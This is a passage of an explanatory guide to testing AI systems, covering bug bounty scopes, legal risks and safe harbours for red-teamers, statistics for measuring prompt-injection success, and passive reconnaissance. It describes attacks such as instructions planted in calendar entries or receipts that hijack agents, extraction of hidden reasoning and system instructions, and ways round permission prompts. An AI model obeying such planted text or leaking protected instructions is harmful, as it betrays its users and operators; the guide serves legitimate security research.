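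The second category is OpenAI's proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. The third is account and platform integrity, which covers ways to bypass controls on automation, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evade a ban. Reports about access to features or data beyond a user's permissions go to the security bounty instead. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommended fixes.

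Many agents connect to other companies' services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data. OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with those companies' terms of service. If a tester connects ChatGPT to a commercial calendar and plants an instruction in an appointment, OpenAI can permit the attack on ChatGPT, but the calendar company's terms may forbid using its service that way. OpenAI cannot give permission on that company's behalf, just as the airline cannot give it on behalf of its model provider. A safer test would use a small calendar server that the tester runs and fills with invented appointments, though the tester would still have to check the terms of any company that hosts it.

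Press reports from 2024 said that OpenAI had warned users who probed the hidden reasoning of its o1 model, the text in which the model worked through a problem before answering. If those reports were accurate, behaviour that once led to a warning can now earn a reward under the category on proprietary information. OpenAI still treats the reasoning as secret, and the testers' reports it pays for can help it stop leaks. Nor does OpenAI promise in the announcement that it won't warn testers. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its models' system instructions, so it excludes techniques for extracting them from its cyber-jailbreak programme.

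### Jailbreaks at OpenAI

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the safety programme, giving as examples those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Some serious jailbreaks could still earn a reward, because OpenAI may reward flaws outside the three categories, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and it can take discrete steps to fix them. A tester who finds a dangerous jailbreak but doesn't know how to fix it cannot tell from this wording whether the report would qualify.

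For some harms, OpenAI runs private campaigns instead. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts could earn $10,000.

NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent in July 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testing began on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for useful partial findings. Researchers still have to apply, meet eligibility criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement, much as they do at Anthropic.

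### How many tries show that an attack works half the time

OpenAI accepts a hijacked agent as a finding only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not specify how many tries a tester must make, although a rate measured over only a few tries is unreliable.

Suppose an injection succeeds in 6 of 10 tries. The observed rate is 60%, but the underlying rate could be quite different because ten tries are few. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For an observed proportion p in n independent tries, its ends are

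(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The attack might therefore fall well short of OpenAI's threshold or comfortably exceed it. With 60 successes in 100 tries, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, and its lower end only just reaches the threshold.

Small samples also lead to wrong decisions in both directions. An injection with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries and so appearing to satisfy the rule. One with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding four times or fewer and so appearing to fail it. Over 100 tries, the 40% injection's chance of reaching 50 successes drops to about 3%.

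Testers can overestimate an injection's success rate by trying many versions and reporting the best result. Suppose a tester writes 20 injections, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each one ten times. The chance that at least one succeeds five or more times is about 96%. The tester should choose the best version first and then measure it on new tries. The report should also state whether each try began in a fresh conversation, because tries within one conversation may not be independent.

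OpenAI does not explain why it chose 50%. A high threshold makes reports easier for staff to confirm and excludes accidents that nobody can repeat, but it is a poor measure of danger. If hidden text in a receipt made the airline's assistant approve a false claim in 5% of uploads, a thief who uploaded 100 receipts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The airline should record such a failure, even though an agent hijack with the same success rate would not qualify at OpenAI.

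### The two programmes compared

The table compares Anthropic's public bug bounty with OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The OpenAI entries on privacy, disruption and publication come from the 2024 version of its rules, which may have changed.

| | Anthropic's public bug bounty | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Looking for flaws in infrastructure and code, from labelled accounts, with the least exploitation that proves the flaw | Testing agents, leaks of proprietary information, and account and platform integrity |
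| Forbidden | Compromising other people's accounts; social engineering; heavy traffic; keeping data; publishing without written confirmation | Violating privacy or disrupting systems; breaking third parties' terms in MCP tests; publishing without authorisation |
| Unpaid but reportable | Jailbreaks, harmful content and other model-safety problems, by email | No channel named for general jailbreaks |
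| Unclear | Whether the safe harbour covers a deliberate search for jailbreaks; how much traffic is too much; when publication becomes possible | How many tries prove a 50% rate; whether a harmful jailbreak qualifies case by case; whether a tester may still receive account warnings |

Some findings fall on the boundary between Anthropic's categories. Claude Code, its programming agent, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic accepts reports of ways around this step, but warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. If planted text causes the model to run a harmful command, the fault may lie in the model's behaviour, the permission software or both. A report of such a case to the public bounty should show which software control failed, because a strange reply from the model alone would count as a content problem.

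### Whose problems the bounties cover

A sceptic could read both scopes as lists of what the companies want found. OpenAI pays for leaks of its own secrets and ways to evade its bans, both of which threaten the company directly. The rewards also favour traditional security. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security programme's top payout for exceptional critical findings rose in November, to far more than the $7,500 that the safety programme offered in March. Anthropic chooses the biology questions in its private programme and judges the answers by its own criteria.

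The companies have reasonable grounds for some of these choices. A jailbreak that makes a model swear does little harm, and paying for thousands of such reports would take staff away from worse problems. The companies' interest in protecting their secrets also doesn't fully explain the choices, since OpenAI lists prompt injection first, although it mainly hurts users, and biological jailbreaks earn large rewards.

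Pressure from outside can also widen what a company asks researchers to find. Anthropic opened its cyber programme after outsiders had bypassed its safeguards and the government had intervened. But that pressure came from a dramatic event. An assistant that gives worse medical advice in one language than in another might never cause such an event, and neither public programme has an obvious category for this problem.

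The criticism is therefore largely right about payment but less so about reporting, since Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports that it does not pay for. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports either company rejects, or why. If both companies published those counts by type of harm, researchers could see which problems testers keep finding outside the paid categories.

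## Testing without an invitation: terms of service, safe harbours and the law

Suppose a researcher pays for a chatbot subscription and wants to know whether the chatbot gives worse medical advice in Welsh than in English, and whether a role-playing request gets round its safeguards. She has accepted the provider's terms of service and has no other agreement with the company. Neither question clearly fits the public bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run, so those companies' promises to bounty hunters may not cover her.

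A researcher who tests a model without the provider's permission faces three risks. The provider can suspend her account without going to court and sometimes without explaining why. It can sue her for breach of contract, because the terms usually incorporate a usage policy that forbids attempts to bypass safeguards. She may also break an anti-hacking law, which in the United States can lead to a private lawsuit or a prosecution. Protection against one risk often doesn't cover the others. For example, a company that promises not to sue can still close the account.

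Researchers seem to worry most about contracts. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk, because ordinary research methods can breach the terms of the service under study. Two American statutes came next, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), followed by defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Researchers can be accused of fraud when they open accounts with false details, for example to see how a service treats different kinds of customer.

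Some participants had abandoned projects or kept quiet about flaws they had found. A stranger offered one participant a large sum for a private stock of undisclosed flaws, but the participant said they did not sell it. Researchers also lost time and money to legal threats when the claim was weak and the company never pursued it. The study is qualitative and covers computer science research in general, so it cannot show how often any of this happens to people who test language models.

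### Seven developers' policies in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For one main system from each company, the paper recorded whether outsiders had API access, whether the company ran a bug bounty or a researcher access programme, and whether it offered a safe harbour (a promise that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account penalties). The paper also recorded whether the company disclosed how it enforced its rules, gave reasons to the users it penalised, and let them appeal.

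The terms of service prohibited much of the research that had revealed weaknesses in these systems, including work on jailbreaks. Companies that offered safe harbours had written them for traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the study, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Meta and Anthropic reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

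Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but they withheld most details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. They also write that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The study is therefore better evidence of what the companies' rules allowed than of how often they punished researchers.

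Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues to describe the effects on research. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some chose milder subjects, testing text when images or connected tools might have revealed worse problems. Much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own computers with no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was imperfect because it left out people who had decided not to do safety research.

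"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, and waive any terms that prohibited it. Researchers would have to test only systems in scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a dispute arose, the researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court, so the company could not decide alone whether she had followed the rules.

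A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. In one version, universities or non-profit organisations would approve researchers in advance and give them API keys, the codes that identify a customer's program. The organisation would answer for any misuse of its keys. In the other version, the company would review suspensions, publish its criteria and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. Longpre and colleagues warn that, under advance approval, companies could pick only a few partner organisations and exclude their critics. Companies might also exempt approved accounts from misuse detection, which would change the system under test.

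### Flaw reports, and what companies have changed since

The 2025 proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, has 34 authors and deals with what happens after someone finds a problem. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report what they find, or tell only one developer when other companies' models have the same flaw. Researchers often don't know what to report, when, or to whom.

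The paper's standard flaw report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. If the flaw is a bad output, the researcher should also measure how often relevant prompts produce it. A report that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 7 of 200 Welsh conversations would meet this requirement.

Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports, offer bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws, and promise not to sue researchers without evidence that they broke the rules. A new disclosure centre would pass each report to everyone affected. This might help in the airline's case, because if a passenger finds a flaw in the assistant that comes from the underlying model, every other business using that model may have it too, and the passenger can't know who they are. But a central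 list of unrepaired flaws would also be useful to thieves, and Longpre and Appel accept that disclosing a flaw early is riskier when several systems share it. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a later paper on reporting AI flaws, efforts to catalogue AI vulnerabilities and incidents remain fragmented.

Companies have adopted these ideas only in part. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government made them. By then, an open letter calling for a safe harbour had gathered more than 350 signatures. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

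Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened paid programmes for some kinds of jailbreak, which require applications and non-disclosure agreements. These programmes give selected researchers clear permission to attack a model, but they don't cover a subscriber who wants to investigate a question of her own. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2026, Anthropic still decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, which was the condition that Longpre and colleagues considered most important to remove.

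### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which any company on its platform can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the Justice Department's protection for security researchers did not necessarily apply to all AI research. The table compares HackerOne's statement with the 2024 proposal.

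| Subject | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action by the company | The company will not sue, makes no DMCA claim and treats the research as authorised under the CFAA | The company will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections |
| Terms of service | The company waives them for the research | The company exempts the research from terms that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis" |
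| Legal action by others | The company makes it known that the research was in good faith | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |
| Accounts | Reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, with appeal and reinstatement | No specific promise |
| Who judges good faith | Someone other than the company alone | Not stated |

HackerOne defines good-faith AI research as testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to make the system or its users safer. Much of the wording follows the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, with two useful changes. The Department covers only security flaws, while "unintended outcome" should also cover problems such as poor medical advice in Welsh. HackerOne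 also drops the Department's word "solely", so a researcher who hopes to publish a paper or win a client has less reason to fear that a mixed motive will disqualify her.

The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition: demanding payment before revealing a finding, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and reverse-engineering or copying a system to create a competing product. The last example depends on the purpose of the work. A university group that trains a small model on a chatbot's replies to study its refusals isn't obviously building a competitor, but a start-up that did the same might be. HackerOne tells researchers who are unsure to ask the company first.

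The most important omission in practice is a promise not to suspend testers' accounts. A company that has exempted research from its usage policy would have a weak case for suspending a researcher for breaking it, but automated systems often make the first decision, and the statement offers no way to appeal. The protection also covers only research that the tester reports while the company's programme is active.

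HackerOne says that a company cannot authorise research on other companies' AI systems and that the statement does not bind third parties. If the airline adopted the statement, a passenger could test the assistant without fear of legal action by the airline, but she would have no such promise from the model provider.

Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles. Neither the statement nor CyberScoop's report of the launch names any participating companies, so a researcher has to check the profile of the company she wants to test. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research, and that OpenAI does so through a network of testers it selects and commissions.

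### The limits of the Justice Department's policy

The CFAA prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Both companies and the government can bring cases under it. On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, even if the research violated the Act.

Within a week, the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out several gaps. The policy protects only people who act "solely" for good-faith research, so prosecutors can still bring a case if they suspect another motive. A later administration can withdraw it. It has no direct effect on private lawsuits and might even encourage them, because the Department implied that the Act applies to research. According to disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, the policy expressly creates no right that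 a defendant could enforce in court.

The policy is more reassuring about terms of service. The Supreme Court read the phrase about exceeding authorised access narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and the Department now accepts that common breaches of a website's terms cannot support a charge. Its example is using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits it. A ban on jailbreaks looks similar, since it restricts what customers may type into a service they are allowed to use.

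The researcher's position changes if the provider sends her an unambiguous written demand to stop, because the policy allows charges against someone who receives and understands such a demand but keeps using the computer. She should therefore stop until she has taken legal advice, even if she disagrees with the provider's reasons. The policy also allows charges when a contract entirely prohibits access to particular computers or files.

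The policy also concerns *security* research, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists inaccuracy, discrimination and toxic content among the subjects that may fall outside it. This gap probably matters little for the researcher asking medical questions in Welsh, because the provider sells answers to questions and she would hardly need a defence for asking them. It matters more for a study that uses many accounts under different names to test whether a chatbot treats people differently.

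### Jailbreaks, new accounts and rate limits under the DMCA

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. Researchers requested one for work on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, but IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported on 25 October 2024 that the Office had refused it.

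The reasons for the refusal largely favoured testers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, concluded that researchers did not need an exemption because Section 1201 probably did not cover their work. A protective measure counts under the statute only if, in ordinary operation, a user has to supply information, such as a password, or apply some process to gain access. The Register found that filters, system instructions and safety training do not work this way, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters failed on 60% of phishing-related content without any attack.

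The Register added that a jailbreak prompt would probably not be circumvention even if those safeguards did control access. The service processes it like any other prompt, and any penalty comes from the provider's interpretation of its terms. Opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban isn't circumvention either. Section 1201 also doesn't prevent researchers from avoiding rate limits, for example by making a program wait before it tries again. The same reasoning would not protect someone who broke through the airline's login page, since a login does control access.

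The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract system instructions that a model had been trained to withhold would be circumvention. A tester who tried to extract the airline's hidden instructions would therefore be in a less certain legal position than one who got the assistant to swear. Both NTIA and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported an exemption.

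The Register also found little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred anyone. One research team had cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension, which an exemption from copyright law would not have prevented. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts to finish his project, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him under Section 1201. The Register criticised the paper by Longpre and colleagues for giving no specific example of research that the section had prevented. Participants in later interviews by Pisaniello and colleagues did describe abandoned projects, but they were discussing legal risk as a whole, whereas the Register was considering only Section 1201 and AI research.

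The finding is not an exemption, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, and a court could read Section 1201 as NTIA did. But a researcher threatened under that section over an ordinary jailbreak can cite the finding in reply, though not against a claim for breach of contract or under the CFAA.

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next round in June 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October it announced that the Register would recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for good-faith security research, listed in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office also grouped proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and invited comments until 22 March 2027. It is unclear from the overview whether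 any of these classes concerns AI research.

### When software does the testing

Many testers send their prompts through a program, and some use an AI agent to choose them. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has clarified who is responsible under the CFAA. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things on request. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

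On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems while the case continued. She found that Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, and on Amazon's cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity.

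The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and other western states, vacated the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by EFF, a digital rights group that had submitted a brief in the case. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused to change the ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

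The ruling is not a general licence for automated testing. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court decided the question on the facts presented, which concerned a browser that a customer operated. A testing company that sends attacks from its own servers might get a different result. The ruling is also preliminary. It covers the CFAA and the equivalent California statute, and Amazon can still pursue contract and tort claims, according to disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026).

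The bulletin concludes that responsibility stays with the person who operates the tool. If the researcher tells an agent to test a chatbot overnight and it enters a system she has no right to access, she cannot easily blame the agent. The tool's maker does not automatically take on her liability. The court did not say that customers may ignore a website's rules, so she still has to ask whether her own access is authorised.

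### Statutory protection in Latvia and elsewhere

A statute could protect researchers from every company at once. Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft of one on 29 July 2026 and took comments until 28 August. According to *Policy Pulse*, it would let people look for vulnerabilities in the systems of essential and important service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. They could access only the data they needed to find a vulnerability, and could not overburden the system or endanger its security, data or continued operation. Companies would have to fix reported flaws and could not use programme terms to narrow researchers' rights.

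The draft's operative text does not mention the researcher's intentions, although the ministry addressed its invitation to "good-faith" researchers. Protection depends largely on what happens to the system. A careful researcher could therefore lose protection if a fragile server crashed, and the explanatory notes favour the system's owner in cases of doubt. *Policy Pulse* argues that researchers control their conduct and intentions but not the results. It suggests adding intent to the rule and presuming that researchers complied unless someone shows otherwise.

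Language models would make this problem worse. A tester may send the airline's assistant a harmless question about baggage and receive another passenger's itinerary. Because the assistant's replies vary, she cannot be certain in advance that a question is safe, yet under the notes, researchers should not act without that certainty. An outcome rule does help system owners, who can prove a server crash more easily than someone's intent. It also gives reckless testers a reason to slow down. But the draft also forbids using a vulnerability to check its effects, and companies such as Anthropic don't pay for a report without a working demonstration.

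The draft also leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged. According to the notes, research within the rules would not be a crime, but the notes do not bind prosecutors or courts. About a month before the consultation opened, Latvian police began criminal proceedings against a cybersecurity expert who had publicly analysed a data breach.

Researchers in the United Kingdom have similar concerns about the Computer Misuse Act. Pisaniello and colleagues write that its definitions of computer crime, like those in the CFAA and the DMCA, appear broad enough to cover much good-faith research.

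Longpre and colleagues note that European Union law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their internal or external adversarial testing. This duty does not by itself give outsiders permission to test. *FLARE-AI* adds that EU and OECD initiatives promote immunity for researchers who act within authorised disclosure frameworks. That immunity would not help a subscriber whose provider had not authorised anything.

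American states have written AI laws for developers rather than researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* reviewed bills in seven states, four of which had become law by August 2026, and found that none creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour. Connecticut comes closest to a safe harbour because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes a test that the system's owner has approved. Draft guidance from NIST recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers, but companies don't have to follow it.

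### Why developers restrict testing, and how researchers answer

Developers have a good reason to forbid jailbreaks, because a researcher's attempt can look identical to a criminal's in the logs. NIST's draft says that developers often cannot tell security research from misuse without more context. If developers allowed jailbreaks by anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim.

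Researchers reply that criminals ignore terms of service anyway, so the restrictions mainly deter honest people. Klyman and colleagues argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws whether or not researchers look for them. They seem right about the search for flaws, but they go too far in saying that safety testing adds no risk. A working jailbreak can help criminals as soon as someone publishes it, which is why the safe-harbour proposals require researchers to report flaws and keep dangerous details confidential. Even with those conditions, a provider can't tell whom to trust while a test is running. Advance approval would help with that, but it would give well-connected researchers an advantage.

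Terms of service also often forbid reverse engineering and automated data collection, because a competitor can collect a model's replies in bulk and use them to train its own. Longpre and Appel object that companies can read such terms broadly enough to deter people from looking for flaws. Measuring a rare failure takes hundreds of conversations, and most researchers will automate them rather than type them by hand. HackerOne excludes work on competing products from its safe harbour without restricting other research. To apply that exclusion, a provider might also need to know which account is doing the research and roughly how many messages to expect.

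The least controversial reason is user privacy. The 2024 proposal bars researchers from looking for other people's data, and requires anyone who comes across it to stop, report the flaw and delete all copies. HackerOne also treats taking sensitive data as a possible sign of bad faith.

Companies also have self-interested reasons to restrict outside testing. Stanford HAI suggests that many avoid it for fear of exposing flaws in their products, and Klyman and colleagues describe many legal teams as risk-averse, especially when no law obliges a company to offer a safe harbour. Concerns about misuse, copying and privacy can justify limits on how people test, but they don't justify making a company the only judge of a researcher's good faith, or letting it suspend her without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Reviewing appeals takes staff time, but the 2024 study found signs of an appeals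 process at three of the seven companies, including Inflection and Midjourney, neither of which offered researchers a safe harbour.

### Before the first prompt

The researcher with the subscription can reduce her risks without waiting for these reforms. Participants in the study by Pisaniello and colleagues recommended considering the law early, collecting as little data as possible and reading the terms closely. Some warned that a university's lawyers represent the university, so a researcher may need her own lawyer. Lawyers told Pisaniello and colleagues that a reply from a lawyer was sometimes enough to end a legal threat.

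She can also write to the provider, describe the test and ask for permission. Clear written permission would resolve the contract problem and much of the CFAA risk, provided she stayed within its terms and touched no other company's systems. She should ask separately whether it protects her account, since the staff who reply may not control the software that suspends accounts. If the provider refuses, she can no longer argue that its rules were unclear. If it does not reply, she still has no permission, and she can either limit the study to ordinary questions or test a model she can run on her own computer.

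## What public documentation and client libraries disclose

A researcher waiting for a provider's permission can begin passive reconnaissance by reading what the provider has published. A company that sells access to a model has to tell customers how to call it, what it costs and what they may not do with it, and it usually makes this information public.

### MITRE ATLAS as a checklist

MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. *ATLAS* (2026) defines the Reconnaissance tactic as gathering information, actively or passively, that an adversary can use to plan later operations. Testers can go through the techniques under this tactic one at a time and ask what each would reveal about their own target.

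| Technique | What the adversary does | What it might reveal about the airline's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Reads papers, preprints and technical blogs to learn how an organisation uses AI | An engineer's blog post about building the assistant |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Looks for known weaknesses in the same class of model | Published studies of the provider's models |
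| Search Victim-Owned Websites | Reads the organisation's own site | The privacy notice, help pages and job advertisements |
| Search Application Repositories | Looks in app stores for software with AI components | Screenshots and version notes for the airline's phone app |
| Search Open Websites/Domains | Searches news sites, social media and similar sources | A press release in which the provider names the airline as a customer |
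| Code Repositories | Searches sites such as GitHub for code the organisation wrote or uses | The provider's client library, or sample code by the airline's staff |
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Identifies the sources that a retrieval system searches | The baggage and refund pages |
| Active Scanning | Probes the organisation's systems directly | Nothing yet, because this is not passive |

MITRE's examples of active scanning include emailing an organisation's service address and checking the reply for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. This is active because the tester interacts with the target. Retrieval sources can be found with or without such interaction. According to MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, an adversary may find them in public documentation or by using the system and watching for references to outside data.

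Passive reconnaissance can still leave traces. MITRE notes that an organisation hosting its own files may learn who accessed them. The airline's web server records visits to its help pages.

MITRE's catalogue describes what criminals do, so a tester can't assume she is allowed to do everything in it. Its *Code Repositories* entry lists accidentally leaked credentials among the things an adversary may find. If a tester finds one of the airline's access keys in public code, she should report it without checking whether it works.

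### What each kind of document contributes

An API reference lists the requests that a service accepts. Anthropic's *Python SDK*, the guide to the company's Python library, describes how customers can upload files, let the model call functions in their own software, and send requests in batches. A tester can look for each of these features in the airline's assistant, although the airline may not use all of them.

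A usage policy helps define failure, since it lists what the provider forbids. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's policy also sets requirements for high-risk uses. Misstating the refund rules might not break any of the provider's rules, but the airline would still count it as a failure.

Published prices help red-teamers estimate an attacker's budget. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Ten thousand attacks of 1,000 tokens each, with 300-token replies, would cost about $200, not counting any tokens the model uses to reason. A stranger attacking through the airline's website would pay nothing, because the provider would bill the airline.

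Billing rules can also reveal something about safeguards. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would resume charging for some refusals that arrive before any output. The change covers three categories, labelled "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", in which the company measures few false positives. A tester learns that the API sorts refusals into categories and that Anthropic considers these three fairly accurate, but not what triggers them.

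A status page records outages. If the assistant stopped answering during one, the tester has a likely explanation that does not involve a filter.

Release notes show when a service changed, and some changes affect the rules of engagement. On 20 October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict that customer instead of the whole business. If the airline uses profiles, Anthropic might respond to a test that looks like misuse by blocking only the test account, and the assistant would keep working for everyone else.

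The notes can also show what happens to test data. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. An airline using that model without such an exception could not promise passengers or testers that every copy of a conversation would be deleted the same day.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers for general use, has additional safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch.

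A tester who knows only that a service runs on "the 5.1 model" could be testing Fable 5.1 through the API, Mythos 5.1 through a trusted-access programme, or Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise customers, so some people without direct access to Mythos can still use its abilities. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, so results from the site may not hold for a business that calls the API with its own instructions.

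Anthropic states which configuration it used for each evaluation. Its general safety tests used Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That result does not measure Fable 5.1, whose extra safeguards might have blocked some of those responses.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's safeguards in two ways in the system card. In the summary the model has "more permissive safeguards", but in the section on evaluation methods it "has no safeguards". The second phrase may be shorthand for how Anthropic tested the model. Until the company clarifies this, a tester should record both descriptions and not assume that vetted customers get a model with no safeguards.

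What counts as a jailbreak can also change between versions. In June, Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 allows everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the same behaviour would now often be ordinary use.

### What a tester can read in a client library

A client library, or SDK, is code that a provider publishes so developers can call its service from their own programs. It runs on the customer's computer, and anyone can open its files. Anthropic has licensed its newest libraries under Apache 2.0, which lets people read, copy and modify the code.

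Type definitions are often the most informative part of a client library. They name each field in a request or response and give the kind of value it can hold. OpenAI says version 2.10.0 of its Python library has type definitions for all request parameters and response fields. The company generates the library from its OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the API. The library is therefore a good guide to the documented interface, but it cannot show how the server works.

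Parameters show what a customer's software can control, such as the system prompt and the tools, but not the values the airline has chosen. Developers' comments can add some context. For example, OpenAI warns in its client code that it may change or remove one of the settings.

Error classes help a tester separate technical failures from refusals. Anthropic's library raises different errors for invalid requests, bad access keys and too many requests, so a tester who calls the API directly can tell a rate limit from a refusal. A passenger using the airline's software usually can't tell them apart, because the software may turn every error into the same apology.

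Anthropic's client library retries certain failed requests twice by default, including those that time out or hit a rate limit. OpenAI's library does the same, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. An attack program with a daily cap of 300 messages could therefore send up to 900 requests if every request failed. Testers can turn retries off or count requests instead of messages.

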